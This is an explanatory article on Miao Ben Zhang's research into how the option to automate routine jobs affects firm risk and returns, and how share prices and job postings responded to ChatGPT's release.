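# Miao Ben Zhang's research on automation, jobs and the value of firms

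## How the option to automate routine jobs affects a firm's value

Miao Ben Zhang is a finance economist at the University of Southern California (USC) who studies how the chance to replace workers with technology affects hiring, profits and share prices. USC Marshall, the university's business school, lists Zhang as an assistant professor of finance and business economics, a visiting researcher at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and an on-site researcher at the Census Bureau. Zhang studied mathematics at Peking University, earned a finance doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2016 and joined USC the same year. Zhang has held the visiting post at the Bureau of Labor Statistics since 2014. The post matters because Zhang's two *Journal of Finance* papers on automation both use the bureau's confidential records of the occupations that individual American workplaces employ.

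Those papers are about machines and software that take over rule-following work. Zhang later studied generative AI, which affects cognitive work that is not mainly routine.

### Routine tasks and expected returns

Labor economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane formalized this approach in 2003. As *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) summarizes it, information technology took over routine cognitive work, such as bookkeeping, and routine manual work, such as assembly-line work, because programmers could write both as fixed rules. People continued to do abstract problem-solving, creative work and complex physical work. Siu and Jaimovich (2019) link the loss of routine occupations to the shrinking share of people in middle-wage jobs over four decades. In Zhang's papers, routine-task labor means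 workers whose tasks follow set rules, such as clerks, production line assemblers, bank tellers, travel agents and tax preparers.

The papers also use the finance concept of expected return, which is the average gain that investors require for holding a share. It differs from a one-off rise in price on good news. Investors who require 8% will pay 92.59 dollars today for a hypothetical share that will pay 100 dollars in a year and nothing after that. If they learn that the payment will be 110 dollars, the price jumps by 10% at once, and whoever buys after the jump still earns 8%. If they instead come to require only 4%, the price rises to 96.15 dollars and later buyers earn 4%. A low expected return therefore means that investors pay more for each dollar of a firm's future profit, and it is not bad news about the firm.

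How much investors require depends largely on when a share loses value. In a recession people lose jobs and their other investments fall, so a share that holds up then works a little like insurance, and investors accept a lower average gain on it. The standard formula, the Capital Asset Pricing Model, is

$$E[r] = r_f + \beta\,(E[r_m] - r_f)$$

where $r_f$ is the return on a safe asset, $E[r_m]$ is the expected return on the whole stock market, and beta ($\beta$) measures how strongly the share moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1 tends to fall 10% when the market falls 10%.

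### The replacement option

Zhang (2019), in *Labor-Technology Substitution*, asked how employing people whom machines could replace affects a firm's beta, and so its expected returns. The firm can choose whether and when to make the switch. Economists call this choice a real option, by analogy with a contract that gives the right to buy a share later at a fixed price; this one is a replacement option. Earlier models of share returns concentrated on growth options, which let a firm produce more. In a doctoral dissertation, *Essay on labor-technology substitution and asset pricing*, Zhang added options that let a firm produce the same output more cheaply.

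The model turns on one assumption, which is that switching interrupts production. A firm that brings in machines has to rearrange the plant, retrain staff and reorganize, and it sells less in the meantime. That is expensive for a firm that is doing well and cheap for one with little profitable work to lose. A stripped-down version of the choice, much simpler than Zhang's full model, is to switch when

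$$S > C + xq$$

Here $S$ is the present value of future labor savings, $C$ is the price of the machines, $q$ is the output lost during the changeover, and $x$ is the profit on each unit of output, which rises and falls with productivity. The firm waits to switch to machines until $x$ drops below $(S-C)/q$.

Some invented numbers show how this reaches the share price. Let the savings be worth 90 and the machines cost 20, and let the changeover cost 100 in lost profit during a boom but only 40 during a slump. Switching in the boom would lose the firm 30. Switching in the slump gains it 30. Now suppose that without any chance to automate, the firm would be worth 1,000 in the boom and 700 in the slump. With the option it is worth 730 in the slump, so its value falls by 27% and not by 30%. If the whole market falls by 30%, the option has lowered the firm's beta from 1 to 0.9. With a safe return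 of 2% and a market premium of 6%, investors then require 7.4% a year where they would have required 8%. (The example ignores the option's value during the boom, which comes from the chance of using it later and would narrow the gap slightly.)

A competitor that automated years ago lacks this protection in a slump because it has already used its option. Firms that still have the option tend to be those that did well in the past and never had a time when switching would have cost them little. The protection benefits shareholders, but routine workers lose their jobs in the slump, when other jobs are hardest to find.

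An opposing effect, called operating leverage, arises because wages are hard to cut quickly. A large wage bill therefore makes a firm's profit swing by more than its sales. Donangelo, Gourio and colleagues (2018) found that firms with a high labor share have profits that are more sensitive to economic shocks, and have higher expected returns. Zhang's model includes this effect too, since routine workers cost more than the machines that could replace them. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

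### What firms with routine workers did in recessions

A test requires data on the work each firm's employees do, which company accounts do not report. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects this information in a survey that records employment and wages for more than 800 occupations in 1.2 million establishments over three-year cycles. The data Zhang used cover 62% of national employment from 1990 to 2014.

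The next step is to decide which occupations count as routine. Tuzel and Zhang (2018), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, describe the procedure. They start from the US Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which rates the skill that each occupation requires in different kinds of task, and rescale the ratings to run from 1 to 10. For each occupation $k$ they then compute a routine-task intensity score:

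$$RTI_k = \ln T_k^{Routine} - \ln T_k^{Abstract} - \ln T_k^{Manual}$$

where "manual" covers only manual tasks that are not routine. With invented ratings, a clerk's job at 8 for routine tasks, 2 for abstract and 2 for manual scores 0.69, while a manager's job at 2, 9 and 1 scores −1.50. Workers in the top fifth of the workforce by this score count as routine-task labor for that year. A firm's routine share is the wages it pays them divided by all the wages it pays.

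Ranking all workers again each year lets the definition keep up with technology, since an occupation that no machine could handle in 1990 may move into the top fifth later. Zhang's public industry-level version of the measure, *Data for: Labor-Technology Substitution*, which runs to 2018, works the same way. The measure can rank firms against each other, but it cannot show whether routine work as a whole is disappearing, because it always classifies roughly a fifth of workers as routine.

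Zhang compared firms only with others in the same industry sector, so that the results would not simply reflect differences between industries such as banking and car making. When GDP growth was low, firms with a high routine share invested more in machines than their peers, especially in computers, and cut more routine-task labor. Among these high-share firms, those that bought more machines made deeper cuts. This result is important because it shows machine purchases and job losses at the same firms, whereas earlier studies mostly used surveys of individuals, which rarely record what an employer bought. It also fits a pattern that Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found across the economy, where routine jobs made up 89%, 91% and 94% of all job losses in the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008 to 2009.

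During recessions, high-share firms also cut their operating costs more and lost less market value than low-share firms. Zhang found no such difference in expansions, as one would expect if the protection comes from an option that firms use in bad times.

Stock returns are consistent with this. Zhang sorted the firms in each industry into fifths by routine share. The fifth with the highest share had betas more than 20% below those of the fifth with the lowest, and returned 3.9% a year less. Both betas and returns fell steadily as routine share rose. After Zhang controlled for operating leverage, the betas of high-share firms were even lower relative to their peers. Operating leverage and the replacement option therefore seem to have opposite effects on risk, with the option having the larger effect.

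The lower beta probably explains less than half of the 3.9%. If the low-share firms have a beta of about 1.2 and the high-share firms about 0.9, a market premium of 6% a year (again an assumed figure) accounts for roughly 1.8 percentage points. The rest could come from kinds of risk that a single market beta misses, or from luck, because Zhang had to use the returns that investors actually received as a stand-in for the returns they required. If cheaper computers kept hurting firms with many clerks and assemblers in ways that investors had not foreseen, those firms' shares would have done badly for that reason alone. The evidence on betas and on behavior in recessions does not have this problem, though the sample, which runs from 1990 to 2014, includes only three recessions.

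### A tax break for equipment

High-share firms also differ from their peers in other ways, such as having higher cash flows, so the recession results do not prove that access to machines caused the job cuts. To show that, it would help to have a change that made machines cheaper for some firms but not others, for reasons unrelated to the firms' performance.

Selale Tuzel, also of USC Marshall, and Zhang studied Section 179 of the tax code, which lets a business deduct the full price of equipment in the year of purchase instead of spreading the deduction over several years. The total deduction stays the same but arrives sooner, which is worth most to firms that are short of cash. Congress raised the federal limit on these deductions from $24,000 in 2002 to $500,000 in 2010. Only some states, 28 of them in 2003, raised the limits for their own taxes along with the federal one. Firms that invest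 heavily in equipment exceed the limits and gain nothing, so in practice only small businesses are eligible.

That makes it possible to compare the gap between eligible and ineligible firms in states that raised the limit with the same gap in states that did not. Anything that affected all the firms in a state, such as a local boom, largely cancels out. Before 2003, computer purchases and employment had grown at similar rates in both groups of states.

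In the published article, Tuzel and Zhang (2021) report that eligible firms added equipment and skilled staff immediately when a state expanded the incentive, and cut routine-task employees after a delay of up to two years. Total employment did not change significantly. In their 2018 working paper, they estimate the effects of a 250,000-dollar rise in a state's limit. Computers rose by 1.7% a year relative to similar firms elsewhere. Skilled employment rose by about 3.4%, and routine-task employment fell by 6% over three years. Unskilled workers in nonroutine jobs, such as drivers and janitors, were not affected.

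The average workplace in the sample had 21 routine, 39 skilled and 42 nonroutine unskilled employees, so these percentages come to a little over one routine job lost and a little over one skilled job gained. The two changes nearly cancel out in a count of total jobs, and only the hiring shows up in the first year.

The delay fits Zhang's assumption that switching is disruptive, but only indirectly. Tuzel and Zhang suggest that firms may keep their routine workers until the new equipment is ready for full production.

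The size of the effect is more surprising, because the working paper calculates that an extra 1,000 dollars of equipment brought an eligible firm only about 9 dollars in state tax benefits, a discount of less than 1%. A 6% fall in routine jobs is a large response to that, even if many small firms are short of cash, and Tuzel and Zhang warn against extrapolating to bigger tax changes. They also draw no conclusions about the whole economy, since out-of-state equipment suppliers may have hired, or about the workers themselves, whom they could not follow after a job disappeared. A later study, *Government Investment Stimulus and Household Balance Sheet Externalities*, did follow individuals. A 100,000-dollar rise in a state's limit was associated with a 0.57 percentage point increase in routine workers' chance of a layoff over three years, relative to other workers. The usual chance was 6.3%.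 So at least some of the lost positions were layoffs rather than unfilled vacancies.

Not every study of such incentives finds that technology replaces employees. According to Equitable Growth's *Recent working paper explores connection between capital investment and labor demand*, Mark Curtis of Wake Forest University and four co-authors used Census data to study bonus depreciation, a similar tax break, in manufacturing plants from 2001 to 2011. They found that the tax break raised both employment and investment, and that machines and production workers were complements, meaning each made the other more useful.

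The model in the 2018 working paper has room for both outcomes. In it a firm's output is

$$Y = L_S^{\alpha}\left(L_R^{\mu}+K^{\mu}\right)^{\beta/\mu} + m\,L_{NU}^{\alpha+\beta}$$

where $L_S$, $L_R$ and $L_{NU}$ are skilled, routine and nonroutine unskilled labor and $K$ is machines. (This $\beta$ is a production parameter and has nothing to do with a share's beta.) Machines and routine workers sit inside the same bracket because they do the same tasks, and a higher $\mu$ makes it easier to swap one for the other. Skilled labor multiplies the bracket, so more machines make skilled workers more productive. Cheaper machines then pull routine employment in two directions. The firm swaps workers for machines, but it also expands, and expansion calls for more of everything. Tuzel and Zhang show that routine employment falls if $\beta/\mu < 1-\alpha$.

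If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the condition holds when $\mu$ is above 0.57, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution above about 2.3. Elasticity here measures how far the mix of machines and workers shifts when their relative price changes. If $\beta$ is instead 0.6, so that the firm can expand with less loss of efficiency, the elasticity has to exceed 7. The condition may hold for only one of two groups, manufacturing plants or the small businesses in Tuzel and Zhang's sample, but neither study tests this directly.

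### When rivals automate too

In Zhang's 2019 model, a firm that automates keeps the savings. Jiří Knesl's *Automation and the displacement of labor by capital* (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2022) drops that assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about shareholders. In Knesl's model, firms adopt labor-replacing technology to gain an advantage over competitors, but the competitors adopt it too, so competition erodes the profits and the firms end up worth less.

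Competition can turn automation into an arms race. In a hypothetical example, several identical firms sell a product for 10 dollars that costs them 9 dollars to make. A new machine cuts that cost to 7 dollars, plus 50 cents a unit for the machine itself. The first firm to buy one earns 2.50 dollars a unit, up from 1 dollar. Then the others buy it too, and competition pushes the price down to 8 dollars, which passes the gains to customers and leaves each firm earning 50 cents a unit. A firm that refused to automate would lose a dollar on every unit, so they all have to, even though they were better off before the machine existed.

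In a 2019 University of British Columbia thesis, *Essays on labor and technology in asset pricing*, Knesl measured each firm's share of displaceable labor using O*NET, a US database of what occupations involve. Firms with a high share lost value relative to others when labor-replacing technology advanced. In the published article, Knesl reports that firms with this negative exposure earn returns about 4% a year higher than others, which would compensate investors for the risk of technological displacement.

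Knesl's premium does not quite contradict Zhang's finding of 3.9% a year less, because the two grouped firms differently. Zhang sorted them by their routine share, and Knesl by how their stocks respond to technology shocks. They also measured replaceable labor differently.

Zhang's and Knesl's models differ in two assumptions. In Zhang's model, the bad event is a fall in productivity across the economy, and the option to automate with machines that were already available reduces the firm's loss. In Knesl's, the bad event is an improvement in the machines themselves, which forces firms to respond even at a bad time. The models also differ in who keeps the savings from automation, which is the firm in Zhang's and mostly its customers in Knesl's. The same firm could therefore hold up better than its peers in an ordinary recession and still lose value on the day a better machine comes out. Whether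 it does depends on how many of its rivals can buy the same machine and how much of the saving they pass on in lower prices.

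## How share prices responded to the release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. It could draft, translate and write code, which was office work that earlier software could not take over. Zhang and two finance economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, Andrea Eisfeldt and Gregor Schubert, asked which firms gained value once investors had seen ChatGPT. They published their first results in May 2023 in *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023). A longer draft with the same title (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) adds far more evidence and a fourth author, Bledi Taska of the company SkyHive.

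The study measures a one-off change in share prices in response to news, which differs from the lower expected returns that Zhang found at firms with routine workers. Prices are useful here because they can move within days, while hiring and profits may take years to respond. But they reflect only what investors expect, and investors can be wrong.

### Scoring tasks, occupations and firms

To find out which firms ChatGPT might affect, Eisfeldt and colleagues started from O*NET's list of 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations. They had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, score each task using rules written by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, some of them at OpenAI. A task scores 1 if ChatGPT alone would at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. It scores 0.5 if that would require extra software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise.

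About 14% of tasks scored 1 and another 22% scored 0.5. Writing supporting code for a website scored 1. Searching public records to prepare a legal case scored 0.5, because ChatGPT could not then look up recent facts. Connecting an air conditioner and mentoring new faculty both scored 0.

The rules given to GPT-3.5 listed what language models could do and assigned a 0 to anything that needed hands or walking. They described a model that could read about 2,000 words at a time and could not handle images, so the scores reflect the tools of early 2023, which were much weaker than today's.

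An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks, and a firm's exposure is the average over its employees:

$$X_O = \frac{1}{N_O}\sum_{T \in O} X_T \qquad\qquad X_f = \sum_{O} s_{f,O}\,X_O$$

Here $X_T$ is a task's score, $N_O$ is the number of tasks in occupation $O$, and $s_{f,O}$ is the share of firm $f$'s employees who work in that occupation. A hypothetical occupation with 20 tasks, of which 6 score 1, 8 score 0.5 and 6 score 0, has an exposure of (6 + 4)/20, or 0.5. The study scores computer programmers at 0.85, general office clerks at 0.74 and tire builders at 0, so a hypothetical tire company with 10% programmers, 30% clerks and 60% tire builders has an exposure of 0.085 + 0.222 + 0, or about 0.31.

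Telemarketers (0.96) and proofreaders (0.95) have the highest exposure scores, while 17% of occupations, including stonemasons, score zero. White-collar occupations average 40%, and blue-collar and service occupations average 9%. Exposure tends to be higher in better-paid occupations and in those that depend on nonroutine analysis, which earlier waves of automation mostly did not affect. Some occupations in Zhang's routine-task labor are also highly exposed, such as bookkeeping clerks (0.87), but assemblers and machine operators mostly are not.

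To test the scores' reliability, the researchers ran GPT-3.5 again on 100 tasks, and its answers matched the earlier ones at least 88% of the time. Its answers matched those of human raters on 72% to 86% of tasks, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Random errors of this kind should mostly average out across an occupation's tasks, and any that remain would tend to make the effect on share prices look smaller than it is.

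Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, raised the more basic problem that a rule based on time saved may pick out the tasks in which ChatGPT replaces people, which could bias the study toward finding substitution. The rule would not count a tool that helped an architect produce better designs in the same number of hours.

The data on each firm's job mix come from Revelio Labs, a company that collects LinkedIn and other résumé profiles. They date from March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so firms had not yet changed their staff in response to it. The resulting scores cover 2,518 listed US firms and average 0.35. Among the 100 largest, IBM has the highest score (0.488) and Starbucks the lowest (0.119).

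These firm scores look too high. If white-collar staff score 0.40 and everyone else 0.09, the average firm would have to be 84% white-collar to reach 0.35, and restaurants and bars, which average 0.24, nearly half. Cooks and warehouse workers are probably less likely to have an online profile, so the data undercount them. This undercount matters less for ranking firms than for measuring how much of their work ChatGPT could speed up, and the main test depends only on the ranking.

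### The Artificial-Minus-Human portfolio

Eisfeldt and colleagues sorted firms into fifths by exposure on November 29, 2022, the day before the release. They then tracked an Artificial-Minus-Human (AMH) portfolio, which buys the most exposed fifth and sells short the least exposed fifth, borrowing those shares to sell now and buy back later. The portfolio gains when the most exposed firms' shares do better than the least exposed firms' shares, whether the market rises or falls. Firms are weighted by market value.

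Exposed firms might also react more strongly to ordinary market swings, so the researchers worked with abnormal returns:

$$AR_t = r_t - \beta\, r_{m,t}$$

where $r_t$ is the portfolio's return on day $t$, $r_{m,t}$ is the market's return, and $\beta$ is the portfolio's usual sensitivity to the market, estimated over the previous six months. If a portfolio with a beta of 1.2 rises 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 0.8%.

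From November 30 to December 14, the AMH portfolio's abnormal return averaged 0.44% a day, or about 5% over the 11 trading days. The average falls to 0.35% a day when the researchers also adjust for patterns in share returns related to a firm's size, price relative to book value, profitability and investment. Average exposure is 44.5% in the "Artificial" group and 26.1% in the "Human" group, a smaller gap than the names suggest.

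Slightly more than half of the gap came from the least exposed firms, which lost 0.23% a day relative to the market, while the most exposed gained 0.21%. The three fifths in between hardly moved. If ChatGPT raised the share prices of the exposed firms, and the market average with them, a firm that it did not affect at all would have a negative abnormal return. The results therefore cannot show that ChatGPT hurt Starbucks, or whether it made the stock market as a whole more valuable.

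A regression on individual firms gives a similar result. Firms with exposure one standard deviation higher had abnormal returns 1.7 percentage points higher, on average, over the period. The authors put the standard deviation at 0.078, but it is only 0.066 among the 2,085 firms in this regression, which would make the difference 1.4 points. The estimate barely changes with controls for size, profitability, debt and other characteristics. Exposure explains only about 5% of the variation in firms' returns, so it would have been a poor predictor of any single firm's return.

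### Labor exposure or AI products

Some firms with exposed employees also sell AI or the equipment it runs on. Nvidia, whose chips train AI models, has an exposure score of 0.468, and its market value more than doubled in 2023. Perhaps the AMH portfolio's returns simply reflected investors' enthusiasm for companies like Nvidia.

Eisfeldt and colleagues tested for product exposure in three ways. First, they compared firms only with others in the same industry. Because each industry has fewer firms, they divided them into thirds instead of fifths. The gap was 0.31% a day within industries and 0.30% across all firms, so it does not come from differences between industries, such as software companies outperforming retailers. Industry accounts for only 31% of the variation in firms' exposure, so most of the variation is within industries.

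They also dropped the technology sector, and the gap after the five-factor adjustment was 0.38% a day, slightly larger than with technology firms included. This suggests that Microsoft, which makes up almost half the combined value of the 15 most exposed large firms, did not drive the gap. The test is weaker evidence about chipmakers, because it removes the information and professional services sectors but keeps Nvidia, Broadcom, Qualcomm and AMD, which are classified as manufacturers.

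The third test deals with chipmakers more directly. The researchers added four measures of product exposure to the regression:

- GPT-3.5's reading of how each firm's annual report describes its business
- the number of times the report mentions AI
- a Goldman Sachs list of companies likely to benefit soon from AI
- the share of employees with AI skills

Goldman Sachs drew up its list in August 2023, when it was already clear which shares had done well, so this is a demanding control. All but the first measure predict higher returns when entered separately. With all four included, a one-standard-deviation increase in labor exposure is still associated with returns 1.4 percentage points higher.

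The authors describe this as a modest reduction from 1.7 points. But the regression with the four product measures also compares firms within industries, and the matching estimate without those measures is 2.2 points. Compared with that estimate, the measures remove almost 40% of the effect, although part of the drop could come from excluding the third of firms that lack data on some measures. The remaining effect is only narrowly statistically significant. Labor exposure seems to have had its own effect, but a good part of the original estimate may have come from what firms sell.

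Firms with more data gained more from having exposed workforces. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rate each firm's annual report from 0 to 3 for evidence of data that a language model could use. For firms rated 0, exposure made essentially no difference to returns. For firms rated 2, an extra standard deviation of exposure was associated with returns about 3 percentage points higher. A second measure, based on how many employees manage data, showed the same pattern.

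Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that, for example, a customer-service chatbot works better when a company can train it on years of its own customer records. A new competitor would not have those records, which could help explain why investors expected established firms to keep some of the gains. In Knesl's model, by contrast, rivals adopt the same technology and competition eliminates the profits. However, data-rich firms are also more likely to sell AI-related products, and the regressions on data do not control for that.

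### Other news in the same two weeks

The study relies on one event, the release of ChatGPT on November 30, but other economic news came out around the same time. That day, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said that smaller interest-rate rises could begin in December. On December 13, US inflation figures came in below forecasts. The next day, the Fed raised rates by half a point, after four rises of three quarters of a point.

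Lower interest rates most help firms whose profits lie far in the future, because investors discount those profits less heavily. Exposed firms, like growth companies, tend to have fewer physical assets and higher market values relative to book value, so they might have gained on the interest-rate news even without ChatGPT's release.

Several of the checks help separate the response to ChatGPT from the response to the Fed. The market adjustment removes the average reaction to the Fed, and the five-factor adjustment removes some of the difference between growth companies and others. Comparing firms within an industry also helps, since software firms and railroads respond differently to interest rates.

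As a placebo test, Eisfeldt and colleagues examined roughly two weeks on either side of the event period and found no significant gap. This shows that exposed firms were not already pulling ahead. But the test is less useful than it looks, because neither period contained a US consumer price report or a Fed decision on rates. It therefore doesn't show how exposed firms respond to inflation news.

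The researchers also tried different event periods. Multiplying their daily averages by the number of trading days shows when the gap opened up:

| Period | Trading days | Gap per day | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 29 to December 7 | 7 | 0.27% | 1.9% |
| November 30 to December 14 | 11 | 0.44% | 4.9% |
| November 29 to December 21 | 17 | 0.28% | 4.7% |

The gap is already statistically significant in the first period, which ends before the inflation report and the Fed decision. This is good evidence that ChatGPT had an effect, although Powell's speech also falls in this period. But about 3 of the 5 percentage points came in the five trading days from December 8 to 14. Investors may have needed time to work out what ChatGPT meant for firms outside the technology sector, and Twitter users were still mentioning it about 50,000 times a day two weeks after its release, down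 from a peak of more than 100,000. However, the timing fits the inflation and Fed news at least as well, so the evidence that ChatGPT had some effect is stronger than the evidence that the effect was 5%.

A direct test would be to check how the same portfolio moved after earlier inflation reports and Fed decisions. Dessaint suggested using a country without access to ChatGPT as a control. Investors there would have heard the same news from the Fed, but they would also have heard about ChatGPT, so the control would be imperfect.

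The significance tests are also limited because they compare the average gap only with its day-to-day variation within the 11 days. Measuring how often this portfolio gains 5% in an ordinary two weeks would require years of returns.

### Profits, discount rates and later events

Even if ChatGPT caused the whole gap, investors need not have expected higher profits. Whelan (2025), in a discussion of *Generative AI and Firm Values*, started from the standard formula for a share price:

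$$P_t = E_t\left[\sum_{s=t+1}^{\infty} M_s D_s\right]$$

where $D_s$ is what the share pays out at time $s$ and $M_s$ is how much investors value a dollar received then. The price rises if investors expect larger payouts, but also if they place a higher value on the same payouts, which means accepting a lower expected return. For a share that pays a constant amount forever, a fall in the required return from 8% to about 7.6% is enough to raise the price by 5%.

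AI could change the return investors require. Whelan pointed to research on how risks to wages affect share prices. An office worker who fears losing a job to AI might want to own shares in the firms that would benefit, as a kind of insurance, and would accept a lower return on them. Whelan also cited Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, who showed that uncertainty about a firm's average future profitability can raise its value, because the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. In either case, the share price could rise with no change in average expected profits.

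Whelan advised looking directly at analysts' profit forecasts, which do not depend on the required return, and studying more events, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's model releases. The 2024 draft does include such forecasts, and they rose more for exposed firms.

Whelan also asked whether the shock was permanent. It did not reverse in the following months. In the May 2023 version, Eisfeldt and colleagues reported that the AMH portfolio had gained more than 9% by March 31, 2023. Part of this gain came in early March, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. The researchers did not treat GPT-4 as a second event, because people had known for months that it was coming. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank that month also disrupted share prices.

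Later evidence differs somewhat. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured changes in AI use over time rather than relying on one release. Their records of actual use covered 380 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) across more than 400 models. Buying shares in the firms most exposed to this measure and shorting the least exposed earned significantly positive returns. But exposure was more negative for occupations that involve a lot of nonroutine analysis, which are among those the earlier study found most exposed to ChatGPT.

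The two results can both be right, because Eisfeldt and colleagues define exposure by what ChatGPT could do for a firm's employees, while Borri and colleagues relate share returns to changes in AI use. Since 2022, investors may also have come to see AI as a competitor to firms that sell analysis, not just as a cheaper way to produce it. It would be risky to assume that the pattern of December 2022 still holds.

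### How the paper changed

The main price result has been stable across versions, though its interpretation has changed much more. The first version reported a gap of about 0.4% a day, and the revised abstract by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) gives a gain of 5% over two weeks.

In May 2023, Eisfeldt and colleagues took no position on whether generative AI would replace workers or make them more productive. They also put more emphasis on losers. Finance and transportation shares fell overall after the release, and more exposed real estate and rental companies did worse than less exposed ones. The researchers suggested that new competitors might displace established firms in some industries, which would make a highly exposed workforce a weakness.

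Taska had joined as an author by the November 2023 draft of *Generative AI and Firm Values*, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2023). In the draft dated March 2024, Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that the gains in firm value came mainly from substitution. That draft uses profit data through the third quarter of 2024, so they revised it after the date on its cover. Taska is still an author on slides from spring 2025, by Eisfeldt, Taska and colleagues (2025), but not on the revised working paper. The paper is forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*.

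The share prices did not show whether AI would replace workers, because a firm can become more valuable either by cutting its wage bill or by getting more output from its existing employees. The answer in the 2024 draft is based on job postings, wages and profits, and on whether AI can do an occupation's core tasks or only its supplemental ones.

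## What the price reaction implies for jobs, wages and owners

A hypothetical firm has ten employees who each cost 60,000 dollars a year. If ChatGPT lets eight of them do all the work, the firm can cut two jobs and save 120,000 dollars a year, which is substitution. If it keeps all ten and sells the extra work they produce, it might earn 120,000 dollars more, which is complementarity. Profit rises by the same amount either way, and so does the share price.

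To tell the two apart, Eisfeldt and colleagues looked at which of an occupation's tasks ChatGPT speeds up.

### Core and supplemental tasks

O*NET classifies a task as core if its relevance score for the occupation is above 67% and its importance rating is above 3. All other tasks are supplemental. On average, 76% of an occupation's tasks are core.

Correcting errors is a core task for proofreaders, so if ChatGPT does it cheaply, employers need fewer proofreaders. Preparing manuals and reports is a supplemental task for architects, while representing clients who are awarding construction contracts is a core one. An architect who spends less time on manuals has more time for clients and may become more valuable to an employer, but only if clients want more of architects' services than they now get. Otherwise, firms need fewer architects.

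The researchers measure the share of an occupation's exposure that comes from supplemental tasks:

$$S_O = \frac{\sum_{T \in O,\ \text{supplemental}} X_T}{\sum_{T \in O} X_T}$$

where $X_T$ is a task's exposure score, as before. If an occupation's task scores add up to 10 and its supplemental tasks contribute 2 of that, the share is 0.2. Among exposed occupations the average is 0.23, and half are below about 0.14. A firm's share is the average over its employees' occupations, with more weight on the more exposed ones.

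O*NET rates how important a task is, which isn't quite the same as how replaceable the worker is. A lawyer's core tasks might include both drafting documents and arguing in court. The measure treats faster drafting as a threat to the lawyer's job, even though ChatGPT cannot argue in court.

### Job postings and wages by occupation

The postings data come from Lightcast, a company that collects online job advertisements, and run from January 2022 to August 2023, nine months after the release. Eisfeldt and colleagues estimate

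$$\ln E[y_{O,t}] = a_O + b_t + Post_t\,(\theta X_O + \eta S_O + \lambda X_O S_O)$$

where $y$ is the number of postings, $a_O$ is the occupation's usual level, $b_t$ captures whatever moved all occupations in a given month, and $Post_t$ is 1 after the release and 0 before. The results are therefore relative to other occupations and can't show whether total hiring fell. This table gives the changes for occupations with exposure one standard deviation (0.209) higher:

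| Outcome | Average effect | If all exposure is core | If all exposure is supplemental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | −8% | −14% | +8% |
| Job postings, within the same firm | −14% | −21% | +15% |
| Hourly wages | −0.5% (not significant) | −1.4% | +1.8% |

The comparison within firms matters because many technology companies, which employ a lot of exposed people, were shrinking in 2023. A firm that cut hiring equally across all jobs would not affect the second row. But some firms may have hired too many office staff during the pandemic and then cut back on those roles, which would look like an effect of ChatGPT. Such overhiring less easily explains the difference between core and supplemental exposure.

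The positive numbers in the last column only compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones when all the exposure is supplemental. But occupations with a high supplemental share also lost postings for reasons unrelated to their level of exposure ($\eta$ is −0.258). The combined coefficients imply that, relative to an occupation with almost no exposure, all of it core, an occupation with an exposure of 0.53 lost about 30% of its postings if its exposure was all core and about 5% if it was all supplemental. At the average exposure of 0.23, the loss was about 15% in both cases. So the type of task made a big difference in highly exposed occupations but almost none in typical ones. Few occupations are close to all supplemental, since only about a tenth of exposed occupations have a supplemental share above two thirds.

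The wage evidence, from a Census survey that runs to October 2023, is weaker. In their introduction, Eisfeldt and colleagues cite a 0.6% fall in wages per standard deviation of exposure, but their table implies about 0.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 0.6% figure also appears in an earlier draft, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), whose wage data began in 2019 instead of 2022, so it may be left over from that version. The 1.4% fall for exposure in core tasks is statistically significant, so the case that exposed workers' pay fell depends on the split between core and supplemental tasks.

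### Fewer postings but few lost jobs

Eisfeldt and colleagues next compared firms' demand for jobs in the most exposed third of occupations. Firms with exposure one standard deviation (0.078) higher cut their postings for these jobs by 11% relative to other firms. Their employment in the same jobs fell by only 0.6%, which is barely significant. When a firm's exposure comes only from core tasks, the estimated declines are 24% for postings and 3.2% for employment.

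The gap exists mainly because postings measure new hiring, while employment also includes everyone hired in earlier years. The average firm in the data posts 159 of these jobs a month and employs 3,936 people in them. An 11% cut is about 17 postings a month, or 0.4% of those employees.

But these cuts add up over time. If each missing posting meant one fewer employee, and the cuts continued through December 2023, the firm would have 5.6% fewer people in these jobs by then. The average shortfall over the 13 months after the release, which is closer to what the regression measures, would be about 3%. That is still well above 0.6%, so slow turnover explains most but not all of the gap. Some postings never lead to a hire, employees may have quit less often as openings became scarcer, and the employment data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people can be slow to update.

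Based on these numbers, people looking for exposed jobs were probably affected more early on than people who already had one. For example, IBM, the large firm with the highest exposure score, announced in May 2023 a halt to hiring for 7,800 jobs that AI could replace.

Schubert said in a May 2026 conference talk, the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), that a firm that posts fewer exposed jobs may also hire for other roles. Schubert added that studies have mostly found small employment effects so far, and suggested that firms might still be experimenting or that gains in some jobs might hide losses in others.

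### Profits and revenue

If exposed firms were saving on labor, their profits should have risen. Analysts did raise their forecasts of 2023 earnings per share more for exposed firms, with a difference of 11 cents, or 2.6%, per standard deviation of exposure. Their forecasts for 2024 and 2025 also rose more for these firms, but the differences were not statistically significant. Eisfeldt and colleagues calculate that the revised forecasts, including those for long-term growth, would justify a 6.7% rise in a firm's value. The actual price reaction was 1.7%, about a quarter of that.

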